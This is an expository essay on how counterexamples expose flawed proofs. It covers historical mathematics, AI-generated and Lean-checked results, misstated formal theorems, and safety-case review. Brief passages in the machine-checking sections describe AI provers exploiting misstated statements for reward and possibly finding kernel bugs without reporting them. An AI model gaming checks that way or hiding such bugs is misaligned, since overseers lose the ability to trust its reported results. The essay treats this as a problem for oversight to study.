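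A few months later Voevodsky changed his mind. "The main theorem is incorrect," he told Nautilus for *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*. He said they had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but had never bothered to check the simple case, where it was false. He added a warning to the paper's entry in his list of publications, crediting Simpson with showing that the theorem was false.

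### Finding the faulty sentence

No one published a precise account of the mistake for several more years. Henry (2017), in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category*, studied the proof in the hope of rescuing Simpson's weaker version. Kapranov and Voevodsky had used diagrams that aren't allowed to contain loops. Henry showed that gluing two of these diagrams together can create a loop, so the result may not be permitted. Their proof of Lemma 3.4 seemed to rely on the result always being permitted. Henry thought this might be one of the problems, and found another reason to think that the lemma was false.

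Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced the failure to one sentence in the proof of the lemma that others had also suspected. According to that sentence, a sequence of elementary moves, such as moving brackets or adding and removing pieces that do nothing, always connects any two diagrams that stand for the same algebraic element.

His counterexample uses two diagrams of a and b changing places, one for each direction. In the strict algebra, both stand for doing nothing. On a sphere, no sequence of moves leads from one to the other, because it would give a deformation that doesn't exist. This is essentially Simpson's refutation, traced back through the proof to a particular claim it contradicts. Simpson had the right example 22 years earlier, but tracing it this way required a better theory of the diagrams.

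The counterexample uses only diagrams that avoid Henry's difficulty with loops, so choosing such diagrams would not have saved the theorem. Anyone who had fixed the difficulty would have known from Simpson's refutation that another flaw remained.

The paper's proof had two halves, and since Simpson hadn't located the mistake, either or both could have been wrong. Hadzihasanovic also proved a version of the first half using different diagrams, which confined the fatal mistake to the second. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), Henry proved one form of the weaker theorem Simpson had conjectured, for structures that combine pieces strictly but do without exact identity elements. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) calls this the most significant progress on the question of how strict such structures can be.

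In another of Voevodsky's papers, by contrast, a step failed but the important conclusions held. From 1993, several groups studied his "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers" in seminars and used it in their work without noticing a mistake in a key lemma. He discovered it in 1999 or 2000, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne was taking notes at his lectures and checking every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. In the simple model of step checks, the miss rate is therefore highest for the authors readers trust most.

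### Cauchy's theorem on sums of functions

A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. In 1821 Cauchy, whose proof about polyhedra Lakatos used in his dialogue, claimed that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is also continuous. In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − (sin 4x)/4 + …

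Every term is continuous. For x between −π and π, the sum of the series is x/2, so it approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as x approaches π from below. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero, and just above π the sum is about −1.57.

Cauchy's reasoning looks sound at first. He splits the total into the sum of the first n terms and a remainder, which is tiny if n is large enough. The sum of the first n terms is continuous, so a small change in x barely affects it. Since neither part changes much, he concludes that the total can't jump.

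The number of terms needed to make the remainder small depends on x. At a point 0.00001 below π, each of the first 1,000 terms is about 0.00001, so they add up to only about 0.01, although the full series sums to about 1.57. Adding more terms makes the remainder small at this point, but not at points even closer to π. The proof requires a single n that makes the remainder small at x and at all nearby points, and no such n exists for Abel's series at x = π.

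The mathematician Philipp Seidel identified this hidden assumption in 1847, 21 years after Abel's example, by asking what must go wrong in the proof when the total jumps. The physicist George Stokes published similar work at about the same time. The missing condition is now called uniform convergence. Ordinary convergence means that for each point and each margin of error ε, there is a number N such that the sum of the first n terms is within ε of the total whenever n is at least N. This N can vary from point to point. Uniform convergence requires that for each ε, a single N works at every point.

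With this condition the proof succeeds. Let S(x) be the total and S_N(x) the sum of the first N terms. For any two points x and y,

|S(x) − S(y)| ≤ |S(x) − S_N(x)| + |S_N(x) − S_N(y)| + |S_N(y) − S(y)|

Uniform convergence makes the outer two terms on the right small for the same N. The middle term is small if x is close to y, because S_N is continuous. The article *Cauchy sum theorem* in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives Cauchy's version as a "non-theorem" next to the corrected version, which it credits to Seidel.

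In Lakatos's terms, Abel's series is like the cylinder, since it contradicts the conclusion but none of the stated steps. Abel could continue his own work without finding the hidden assumption, because he was studying power series, sums of the form c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, and proved the continuity result he needed for them separately.

Cauchy may not have been wrong. He published a revised version of the theorem in 1853 and, according to nLab, denied that the proposed counterexamples counted, because those series didn't converge everywhere in his sense. Lakatos argued that Cauchy had a different idea of the number line and meant something closer to uniform convergence, in which case his theorem was true. Historians still disagree, and *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (Katz, 2021) compares two approaches to interpreting the *Cours*. Cauchy may have been redefining convergence to exclude the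 counterexamples, which Lakatos called monster-barring, or Abel and Seidel may have refuted a claim he never made.

### Blum's paper and arguments that prove too much

Some refutations apply an argument's method to a case where the answer is already known. If the method gives the wrong answer there, it must contain a mistake, and the overseer can conclude this without knowing whether the original conclusion is true.

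On 11 August 2017 the computer scientist Norbert Blum posted *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem*, a 38-page argument that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but proving it is one of the most famous open problems in the field.

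Blum studied circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. If some NP problem requires circuits that grow exponentially with the size of the input, P and NP are different. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates, called monotone circuits, can't efficiently detect cliques, groups of points in a network that are all joined to one another. Blum claimed that a later version of Razborov's method also worked for circuits with NOT gates.

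The new lower bound was exponential, which would have been an enormous advance if correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP* that Blum himself had long held the record for the best lower bound on the circuit size of an explicit function. That bound was only about 3n gates for n inputs.

The objection came from a function described by Éva Tardos. Computing it requires exponentially large monotone circuits, but polynomial-size circuits are enough if NOT gates are allowed. Blum's method implied that the function needs exponentially large circuits even with NOT gates, which is false. The blog post *NOT So Powerful* (2017) explained how such a function works, but at first it described a related quantity instead, one that nobody knows how to approximate efficiently. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the correct function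 still separates the two kinds of circuit.

Tardos's function refuted the general claim about circuits that Blum used to argue that P does not equal NP. Blum's argument therefore deserved no credit, but the function did not show that P equals NP, so nobody had a reason to change their mind about that question.

Blum withdrew the paper on 30 August, writing, "The proof is wrong." He said he needed some time to explain precisely what the mistake was. In his explanation, *The mistake in “A Solution of the P versus NP Problem”* (2017), dated 11 October, he first observes that Tardos's function means the proof of Theorem 6 has to be wrong, and then locates the error.

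To handle NOT gates, Blum had simplified the formulas in a circuit by removing negated variables. Suppose one input to an AND gate is "x and y" and the other is "not x, and z". The gate's output is always false, since x can't be both true and false. Removing "not x" turns the second input into "z". If x, y and z are all true, both simplified inputs are true, although the gate's output should still be false. So the simplified inputs no longer determine the gate's value.

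Razborov's method replaces parts of a circuit with simpler approximations and limits how many test cases each replacement can get wrong. For example, replacing "x or y" with "true" causes no error in a monotone circuit when x is true, because "x or y" was already true. After Blum's simplification, the same replacement can cause an error elsewhere, so his limit on the number of errors no longer holds. Blum reported that Theorem 5, which describes the simplified formulas, is still correct.

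### Signs that a claimed proof is wrong

Experts often have to decide whether a surprising paper is worth reading before anyone has refuted it. In 2008 Aaronson published a list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Some concern the presentation, such as not using TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics, or dwelling on a result's philosophical implications. Others concern the argument. Its techniques may seem too weak for the problem, it may conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper doesn't mention, or it may seem to prove something much stronger that could be false.

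In 2010 he added a list of warning signs for claimed proofs about P versus NP. One is that the author can't explain why the proof fails for similar problems that are known to be easy. Blum's paper failed a version of this test.

Yet the paper did well on a quick reading. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reported that the mathematician Colin Wright thought it passed both of Aaronson's lists, and Aaronson agreed that it was clearly written and passed many of the most obvious checks. Asking whether an argument proves too much works only if someone thinks of the right case to try. On 17 August, the blog post *on the edge of eclipses and pnp* (2017) raised an "issue" with the proof's structure but stressed that it was not a flaw.

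Critics called Aaronson dismissive, and one claimed he had ignored the proof because he irrationally believed that any correct proof would have to be impossibly difficult. His doubts proved justified, but there is a real danger of dismissing a correct proof this way. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 claimed breakthroughs are correct, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of the wrong papers and 30% of the correct ones. A reader who discards every paper with the sign avoids 89,910 wrong papers but also loses 30 of the 100 correct ones. The sign is useful for deciding what to read first, but it isn't a good enough reason to reject a paper that someone can easily check in another way.

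### The invariant subspace problem

A recent counterexample could easily have looked suspicious by these standards. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, credited to an internal Claude research model, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like those of ordinary space, and it is separable if a countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point. A linear operator moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, moves most points but maps its axis to itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace.

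In 2023 the mathematician Per Enflo posted a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. He was unusually well qualified to judge the question, since he had found the first operator without one in the broader class of Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. Claude's paper constructs a Hilbert space operator with no invariant subspace, so Enflo's proof must contain a mistake.

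An overseer comparing the two papers can rely on more than their authors' reputations. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the counterexample had passed a machine check. Four days after the counterexample's release, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) described rebuilding the formal proof separately and running it through three proof-checking programs, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because a counterexample in some other Banach space would not have been new and would not have contradicted Enflo.

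It is unclear whether anyone had found a specific error in Enflo's proof before the counterexample appeared, or has found one since. Mathematicians had continued to treat the problem as open. They can now look for the mistake by applying each step of Enflo's argument to the counterexample operator, although his intermediate claims may be hard to test.

### Comparing the four cases

| Theorem or claim | Kind of refutation | Time from refutation to located flaw | What readers did meanwhile | What survived |
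|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ∞-groupoids describe every shape | Proof that they can't describe a sphere | 22 years | Many avoided the theorem, but few challenged it | A version of the first half, and a weaker theorem |
| Sums of continuous functions are continuous | A series whose total jumps | 21 years | Abel proved what he needed separately | The theorem, if convergence is uniform |
| A method for monotone circuits also works with NOT gates | A function for which the method gives a false bound | Less than two months | The author withdrew the paper | Theorem 5 |
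| Every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace | A machine-checked counterexample | Unknown | Before the refutation, they treated the problem as open | Unknown |

The refutations were strong despite the long delays in finding the errors. Abel's series takes only a little trigonometry to understand, and the key calculation in Simpson's argument takes two lines. The flaw in Blum's proof was found much faster, partly because Blum accepted the objection and knew his proof well enough to trace the flaw. Voevodsky also knew his own proof, but he believed for 15 years that the objection was wrong.

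These cases can't show how often an overseer should side with a refutation, because the refutation was right in all of them, at least on the usual reading of Cauchy. Cases in which the refutation was wrong are harder to find. When a supposed counterexample fails, its author often withdraws it and the theorem stands, leaving little to write about. The 1996 paper that wrongly ruled out a mathematical object is a useful exception.

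## Machine-checked proofs of false or wrong statements

The five-page counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was easy to trust because a computer had checked every step. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) do this by breaking a proof into very small inferences.

A person or an AI model writes the proof in a compact form, often calling on automated procedures to fill in the details. The software expands it into a complete proof in which every inference follows one of a few fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference. *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains that users have to trust only the kernel. It rejects anything that doesn't follow, so the procedures that find a proof can be full of bugs and an AI can guess wildly. Lean's chief architect adds that users can export a finished proof and check it with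 a separate program (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*, a talk on machine-checked mathematics and verified programming).

The schoolbook proof that 2 = 1 would fail in Lean at line 5, which cancels a − b from both sides. Lean requires a proof that a − b is not zero, and the author can't supply one because a equals b. Dividing both sides by a − b instead gives only 0 = 0, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, and 2 = 1 doesn't follow from that.

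In the error model, a kernel has a miss rate close to zero, so a proof of a million steps is almost as safe as a proof of twenty. The remaining risk is mostly that the statement proved is not the one intended.

### A true theorem about overdrafts

Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets customers overdraw their accounts. An engineer writes this in Lean:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
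    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorem is that for any balance and withdrawal, the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero. The text after ":=" is the whole proof. It cites the fact that no natural number is less than zero, and Lean accepts the proof.

The theorem is true, but it is no use to the bank. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero, and 50 − 80 is 0. A customer with £50 who withdraws £80 is still £30 overdrawn. If the engineer had used integers (ℤ), which can be negative, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. Even that version would have been the wrong theorem, because it doesn't mention the software. The bank needs to know that whenever the software approves a withdrawal, the withdrawal is no larger than the balance.

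Checking the steps cannot catch this mistake, because every step is correct. Theorems can also be true because nothing satisfies their hypotheses. For example, every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no such primes.

A wrong definition is harder to spot, because it may be in a different file from the theorem. Ordinary and uniform convergence differ mainly in whether "for every point" comes before or after "there is a number N". An author who swapped these phrases when defining ordinary convergence could get Lean to accept Cauchy's 1821 theorem word for word. Abel's series would still be a counterexample to the theorem as it is usually understood.

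### How often formal statements are wrong

Mathematicians get formal statements wrong fairly often, even when they are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote the statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal in Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had AI models audit them. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another 7 cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The researchers corrected all of these problems before release, and nobody has found another misstatement since.

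They also report that by October 2026 the maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections to misstated ones. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several.

Such mistakes become more serious when an AI searches for proofs. If a mistake makes a statement easy to prove, the search will tend to find the easy proof, and an AI trained on accepted proofs earns the same reward for it as for a proof of the intended statement. The Chinese technology journalist 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* that an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, all of which had passed machine checking. They included false statements, theorems that were true only because nothing satisfied their hypotheses, and unreliable axioms.

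Writing a theorem formally can also expose gaps in the original. *KAPPA* (2026) describes AI agents that check the proofs in statistics papers with Lean. In one paper with twelve results, the agents found a gap in an induction step, which a published correction had already acknowledged, and also recorded issues with eight of the results. One lemma omitted the condition that a random quantity is always positive, and it fails if the quantity is always zero. The paper's journal version added the condition but still has most of the other problems.

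The difficulty grows with the complexity of the subject. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a review of a Lean proof about the equations physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. The reviewers thought a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

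### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day later, which contained a sign error, had no Lean code, so the error is no evidence against machine checking. It is unclear how OpenAI learned of the error, but Lean's kernel would almost certainly have rejected the step, since it catches this kind of mistake.

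OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof and in others to correct a statement. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate of correctness, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena post, as quoted by the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, reported that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems didn't state the paper's main theorem.

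One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which the post calls impressive but not the headline result. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems. The post's author suspects that some formal proofs were unfinished and that OpenAI released what it had. theHigherGeometer believes the same is true of a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, which grew out of the idea of Grothendieck's that Kapranov and Voevodsky had tried to prove.

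An overseer can therefore learn little from a label such as "checked in Lean" until someone has compared the formal theorem with the claim. *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a Lean badge on whole families of related papers, so a reader can't tell from the badge which theorem it covers. Xena concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but that people should run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. In many cases, including the October release, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

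Machine-checking only some of a work's claims is sometimes enough to settle a conjecture. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on spaces with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of which curves are smooth. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spaces needs separate support.

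Even when the formal theorem fully matches the claim, most people still rely on others. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. This authority is better than most because anyone with a computer can repeat Lean's check. But only an expert in the subject who can also read Lean can repeat the comparison between the formal theorem and the intended one.

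### Axioms and kernel bugs

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three standard axioms, but authors can add others. If an added axiom is false, it may let them prove any statement, with every step correct.

Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof to fill later. Lean accepts the file but issues a warning, which software that looks only for errors can miss. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compares AI provers that see their failed proof with provers that simply try again. The researchers found 224 outputs that had been counted as successes despite this warning. All but 7 came from attempts in which the model hadn't seen its failed proof, so counting them had made trying again look better than it was.

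Kernel bugs are much rarer, but they happen. Coq's kernel includes a fast evaluator for long calculations, which used to store the label of each case of a type in a single byte. A byte has only 256 possible values, so in a type with more cases than that, two different cases could get the same label, and the evaluator would treat them as equal. In 2015 Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot used this to prove a contradiction. The developers fixed the evaluator and added the example to the tests they run on new versions.

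Few proofs involve a type with hundreds of cases, so hardly anyone would have run into this bug by accident. But an AI rewarded for every accepted proof might well find such a bug, and would have no reason to report it. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, and Xena links to a post-mortem that de Moura published in August 2026.

### The code around a verified program

When the theorem is about software, the program also has to run in the world that the proof assumes. Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that let several computers keep consistent copies of the same data. Their developers had proved important properties of all three with proof assistants or similar tools. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

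| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified, but it does report bugs in the proofs' assumptions and in the verification tools. The proof for a system called Chapar assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. Real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could leave copies of the data inconsistent. One of the tool bugs could make the software report a successful verification when the prover had crashed.

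These were research prototypes, so the bug counts are a poor guide to how many bugs verified software contains today. The locations of the bugs are more useful. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Newer tools have removed some of these boundaries. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and then proved the new version correct for every input. Programs and proofs are both written in Lean, so no translation layer separates the code from the theorem. But the proof still doesn't cover the compiler, the hardware, or the original C library.

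### When an accepted proof meets a counterexample

An overseer who has both a machine-checked proof and an apparent counterexample should suspect the formal statement much more than the kernel. Suppose that the statement has a 5% chance of misstating the intended claim and that an accepted proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of depending on a kernel bug. If either has happened, the claim is false half the time. An apparent counterexample turns up for 90% of false claims and 1% of true ones. Given a counterexample, the chance of a misstatement is then about 70%, the chance that the counterexample is mistaken is about 30%, and the chance of a kernel bug is about 0.1%. The assumed numbers are guesses, but any plausible ones would give the same order.

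The overseer can therefore investigate in this order:

1. **Does the counterexample satisfy the formal hypotheses and violate the formal conclusion?** The best way to find out is to write it in the proof assistant. In the bank example, 50 and 80 are natural numbers, so they satisfy the hypotheses. But the formal conclusion is 0 ≤ 0, which is true. The formal theorem survives, and the overseer has learned that its subtraction is not the bank's.
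2. **Which axioms did the proof use?** Lean has a command that lists them, including any use of "sorry".
3. **Does an independent checker agree?** The overseer can export the proof and run it through other kernels, as auditors did with the invariant subspace counterexample. This guards against a bug in one kernel or a tampered installation. It can't reveal a misstatement, because every checker receives the same statement.
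4. **Can the two proofs produce a contradiction?** If the proof assistant accepts both the theorem and a proof that the counterexample violates it, anyone can combine them into a proof that 0 = 1. Either an axiom is then false or the kernel has a bug, and other results that depend on the same fault lose their support too. The overseer can cut the combined proof down to the smallest part that still gives a contradiction, which should reveal the cause.

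If the counterexample is a crash in a running program, the overseer may be unable to state it in the proof assistant. The overseer should then check the code and hardware around the verified part.

The list of what a proof used can be useful even when every axiom is standard, because a proof about the real world also depends on a model of it. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an AI system that plays a game, writes down the rules as it understands them, and proves in Lean that winning requires at least a certain cost. In two of six runs, the proofs were valid but the bounds were wrong. The researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win existed, which is a global refutation. The system reviewed its rules, tested them in the game and corrected both bounds. In one game, it hadn't known that a player collects fuel by growing onto it, and the corrected bound fell from 20 to 19.

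The researchers then inserted a single false rule into a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move the model predicted wrongly. Claude had the proof and could play the game, and it succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. With a list of the rules the proof had used, it succeeded in 29. When the researchers told it which rule was false, it succeeded in 30, so the list helped almost as much as naming the false rule.

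### Two disputed counterexamples

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model. One refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Roughly, the conjecture was that if two groups meet certain conditions and give rise to the same algebra, they must be the same group. The model constructed two different groups with the same algebra and proved in 37,000 lines of Lean that they meet the conditions.

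The next day J. L. Nielsen argued that one of the groups fails the conditions. 梦晨 reports that Nielsen had traced the Lean code line by line and thought the lemmas about one condition covered a transformed version of the group, leaving out some elements of the original. He suggested that the code might define a condition wrongly, prove it for only part of the group, or describe a different group from the one in the accompanying paper.

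Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they passed its checks. If they had been about the same group and conditions as OpenAI's theorem, the two proofs together would have shown that Lean or its axioms are inconsistent. More likely, they were about different things, so the dispute was over which of them matched the conjecture. Later evidence favours OpenAI's conclusion. In *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* and a follow-up review of all ten results, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) found no confirmed error in any main result that had survived scrutiny by 27 August. They also report independent support for the conclusion that the conjecture is false. They helped write some of the assessments they reviewed, so the review isn't fully independent, but it suggests that the conjecture is false even if Nielsen was right about the group in OpenAI's theorem.

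Sienicki and Sienicki had raised their own objection to a different result, about games two players play many times in parallel. One lemma in OpenAI's proof uses a procedure that selects games one at a time. As they read it, the procedure continues as long as the players' average chance of winning the remaining games is above some small number δ, and each time picks a game that the players have more than a δ chance of losing.

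They gave a simple counterexample. Let δ be 0.1, and suppose the players win both of two games with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose both. The average chance of winning is above δ, so the procedure has to continue. But the chance of losing each game is 0.05, so there is no game to pick. Sienicki and Sienicki repaired the proof by replacing the chance of winning with the chance of losing in the first condition. If the average chance of losing is above δ, at least one game must have a chance of losing above δ. The lemma was true as stated, and nothing else in the proof had to change.

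Sienicki and Sienicki later withdrew the counterexample. OpenAI's formula had a bar over the symbol for winning, which turns it into the symbol for losing, but the bar was lost when software extracted the text from the PDF. The original condition was the one they had proposed as a repair. Their arithmetic was correct, but the formula it refuted was not in OpenAI's paper, and checking the printed page would have shown this. They now recommend that reviewers keep withdrawn objections on the public record, with the reason for withdrawing them.

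## Safety-case review when evidence contradicts the main claim

No proof assistant can certify that an aircraft or an AI system is safe, because the argument for its safety depends on tests, estimates and guesses about how people will use the system. Reviewers of a safety case have to check these by judgement, and they miss far more errors than a proof assistant's kernel does. They may also have to act on evidence against the conclusion while the system is in use and could hurt someone.

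### From the main claim down to the evidence

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. The main claim of its safety case is that at most 1 answer in a million gives a customer a dangerous dose. Three sub-claims support it:

1. Before any filtering, at most 1 answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose. Pharmacists read 10,000 answers and found four.
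2. A filter that compares doses with a table of safe limits misses at most 1 dangerous dose in 1,000. It caught all 5,000 that testers wrote to try it out.
3. The filter checks every answer. The server logs show no exceptions.

The second part of each item is the evidence. Multiplying the first two rates gives the main claim only if the filter catches the assistant's own mistakes as reliably as the ones the testers made up. Safety engineers call this kind of assumption a side-claim. It explains why the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above them, and the argument doesn't need one if the sub-claims logically imply that claim.

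A full case has many more levels and also states what it covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two limits that engineers set early. The system boundary separates what the designer is responsible for from everything else. If it is too narrow, nobody is responsible for some risks. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, the pharmacy would have to decide whether the assistant may answer questions about children's doses.

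Now suppose hospitals report that two of the assistant's first 20,000 answers led customers to take dangerous doses. If the main claim were true, the chance of two or more such answers would be about 1 in 5,000. The reviewers recheck the three sub-claims and find nothing wrong.

The flaw is in the side-claim. The testers had written every dose in milligrams, but the assistant told both customers to take twice their usual dose, so the filter had no number to look up. The pharmacy has to decide what to do before anyone has found this flaw.

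### How reviewers record a doubt about the conclusion

Engineers have developed two methods for tracking doubts in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) summarises one of them, eliminative argumentation, in which reviewers build confidence by raising doubts and removing them one by one. The method uses Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters. The hospital reports rebut the main claim, and a suspicion that the testers' doses don't resemble the assistant's undercuts the multiplication. The method also adds undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust a piece of evidence, such as the possibility that the pharmacists were tired when they read the 10,000 answers.

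Reviewers can mark an inference "Is OK" and stop questioning it only if its premises are logically equivalent to its conclusion. The pharmacy's multiplication doesn't qualify, so a strict reviewer would have kept looking for ways it could fail.

Even after every doubt about the sub-claims is resolved, the hospital reports still count against the main claim, because nobody has shown that the reports are wrong. If a pharmacy has resolved 19 of 20 recorded doubts and the twentieth concerns two poisonings, its case has failed, even though the pharmacy might describe it as 95% finished. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends answering a rebutting defeater with a negated sub-claim. Here, the new sub-claim would be that the assistant's advice did not cause the two poisonings, and the pharmacy would need evidence for it, such as transcripts showing that the customers had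 ignored the advice.

The other method is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed for systems that change too fast for older ways of certifying them. Its arguments should be as deductive as possible, so that the sub-claims and side-claims together imply the claim above them. This makes a rebuttal more informative. If the hospital reports are right and the argument is deductive, at least one sub-claim or side-claim must be false, even if they all did well in review, and the reviewers know they have to reopen those claims.

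Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to search systematically for defeaters and to write countercases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce confirmation bias. For the pharmacy, a countercase would need sub-claims that the hospitals recorded the doses correctly, that the customers got them from the assistant, and that they followed its advice. Reviewers can then check the countercase as carefully as the original argument.

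A safety case's main claim can lose its support even if reviewers can neither refute the reports that contradict it nor find the faulty claim in the argument. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case under Assurance 2.0 is incomplete, and its main claim unsupported, until reviewers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

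Safety-case review has to allow residual doubts to be accepted, since someone can always suggest that the engineers have overlooked something. A developer under pressure could abuse this by filing the hospital reports as a residual doubt and carrying on. But two poisonings in 20,000 answers is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the claimed limit. The pharmacy can't accept that doubt and keep the main claim. It would have to defend a much weaker claim and ask whether anyone would approve the assistant on that basis.

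### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. On 7 January 2013, one caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan.

NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board on the Boston fire, sets out the safety argument that Boeing had made before certification. In outline, it went like this:

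1. About 14,000 similar cells in industrial use had never failed, so a 787 battery would vent smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours.
2. In a 2006 test, the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, but its neighbours did not vent. A short circuit would therefore affect only one cell and would not start a fire.
3. The only known way for a battery to catch fire was overcharging, and the design made that rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

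Boeing's engineers and representatives authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviewed the tests and analyses, and the argument passed their review.

When the second battery failed, the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. If the prediction applied to each of a plane's two batteries separately, the chance was still about 1 in 19,000.

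Suppose an official had been 99.9% sure of Boeing's figure, and thought that if it was wrong, the true rate was probably about 1 in 100,000 hours. After one failure in that many hours, the official should still have been about 93% sure of Boeing's figure, but after two, only about 12% sure. The FAA's decisions followed the same pattern. Four days after the Boston fire, it announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the planes keep flying. On the day of the Takamatsu landing, it ordered US operators to ground them until they made an approved change to the battery system, and other countries did the same. But if a battery fire in flight is bad enough, being 93% sure is well short of what is needed to accept the risk, and the first fire would have been reason enough to ground the planes.

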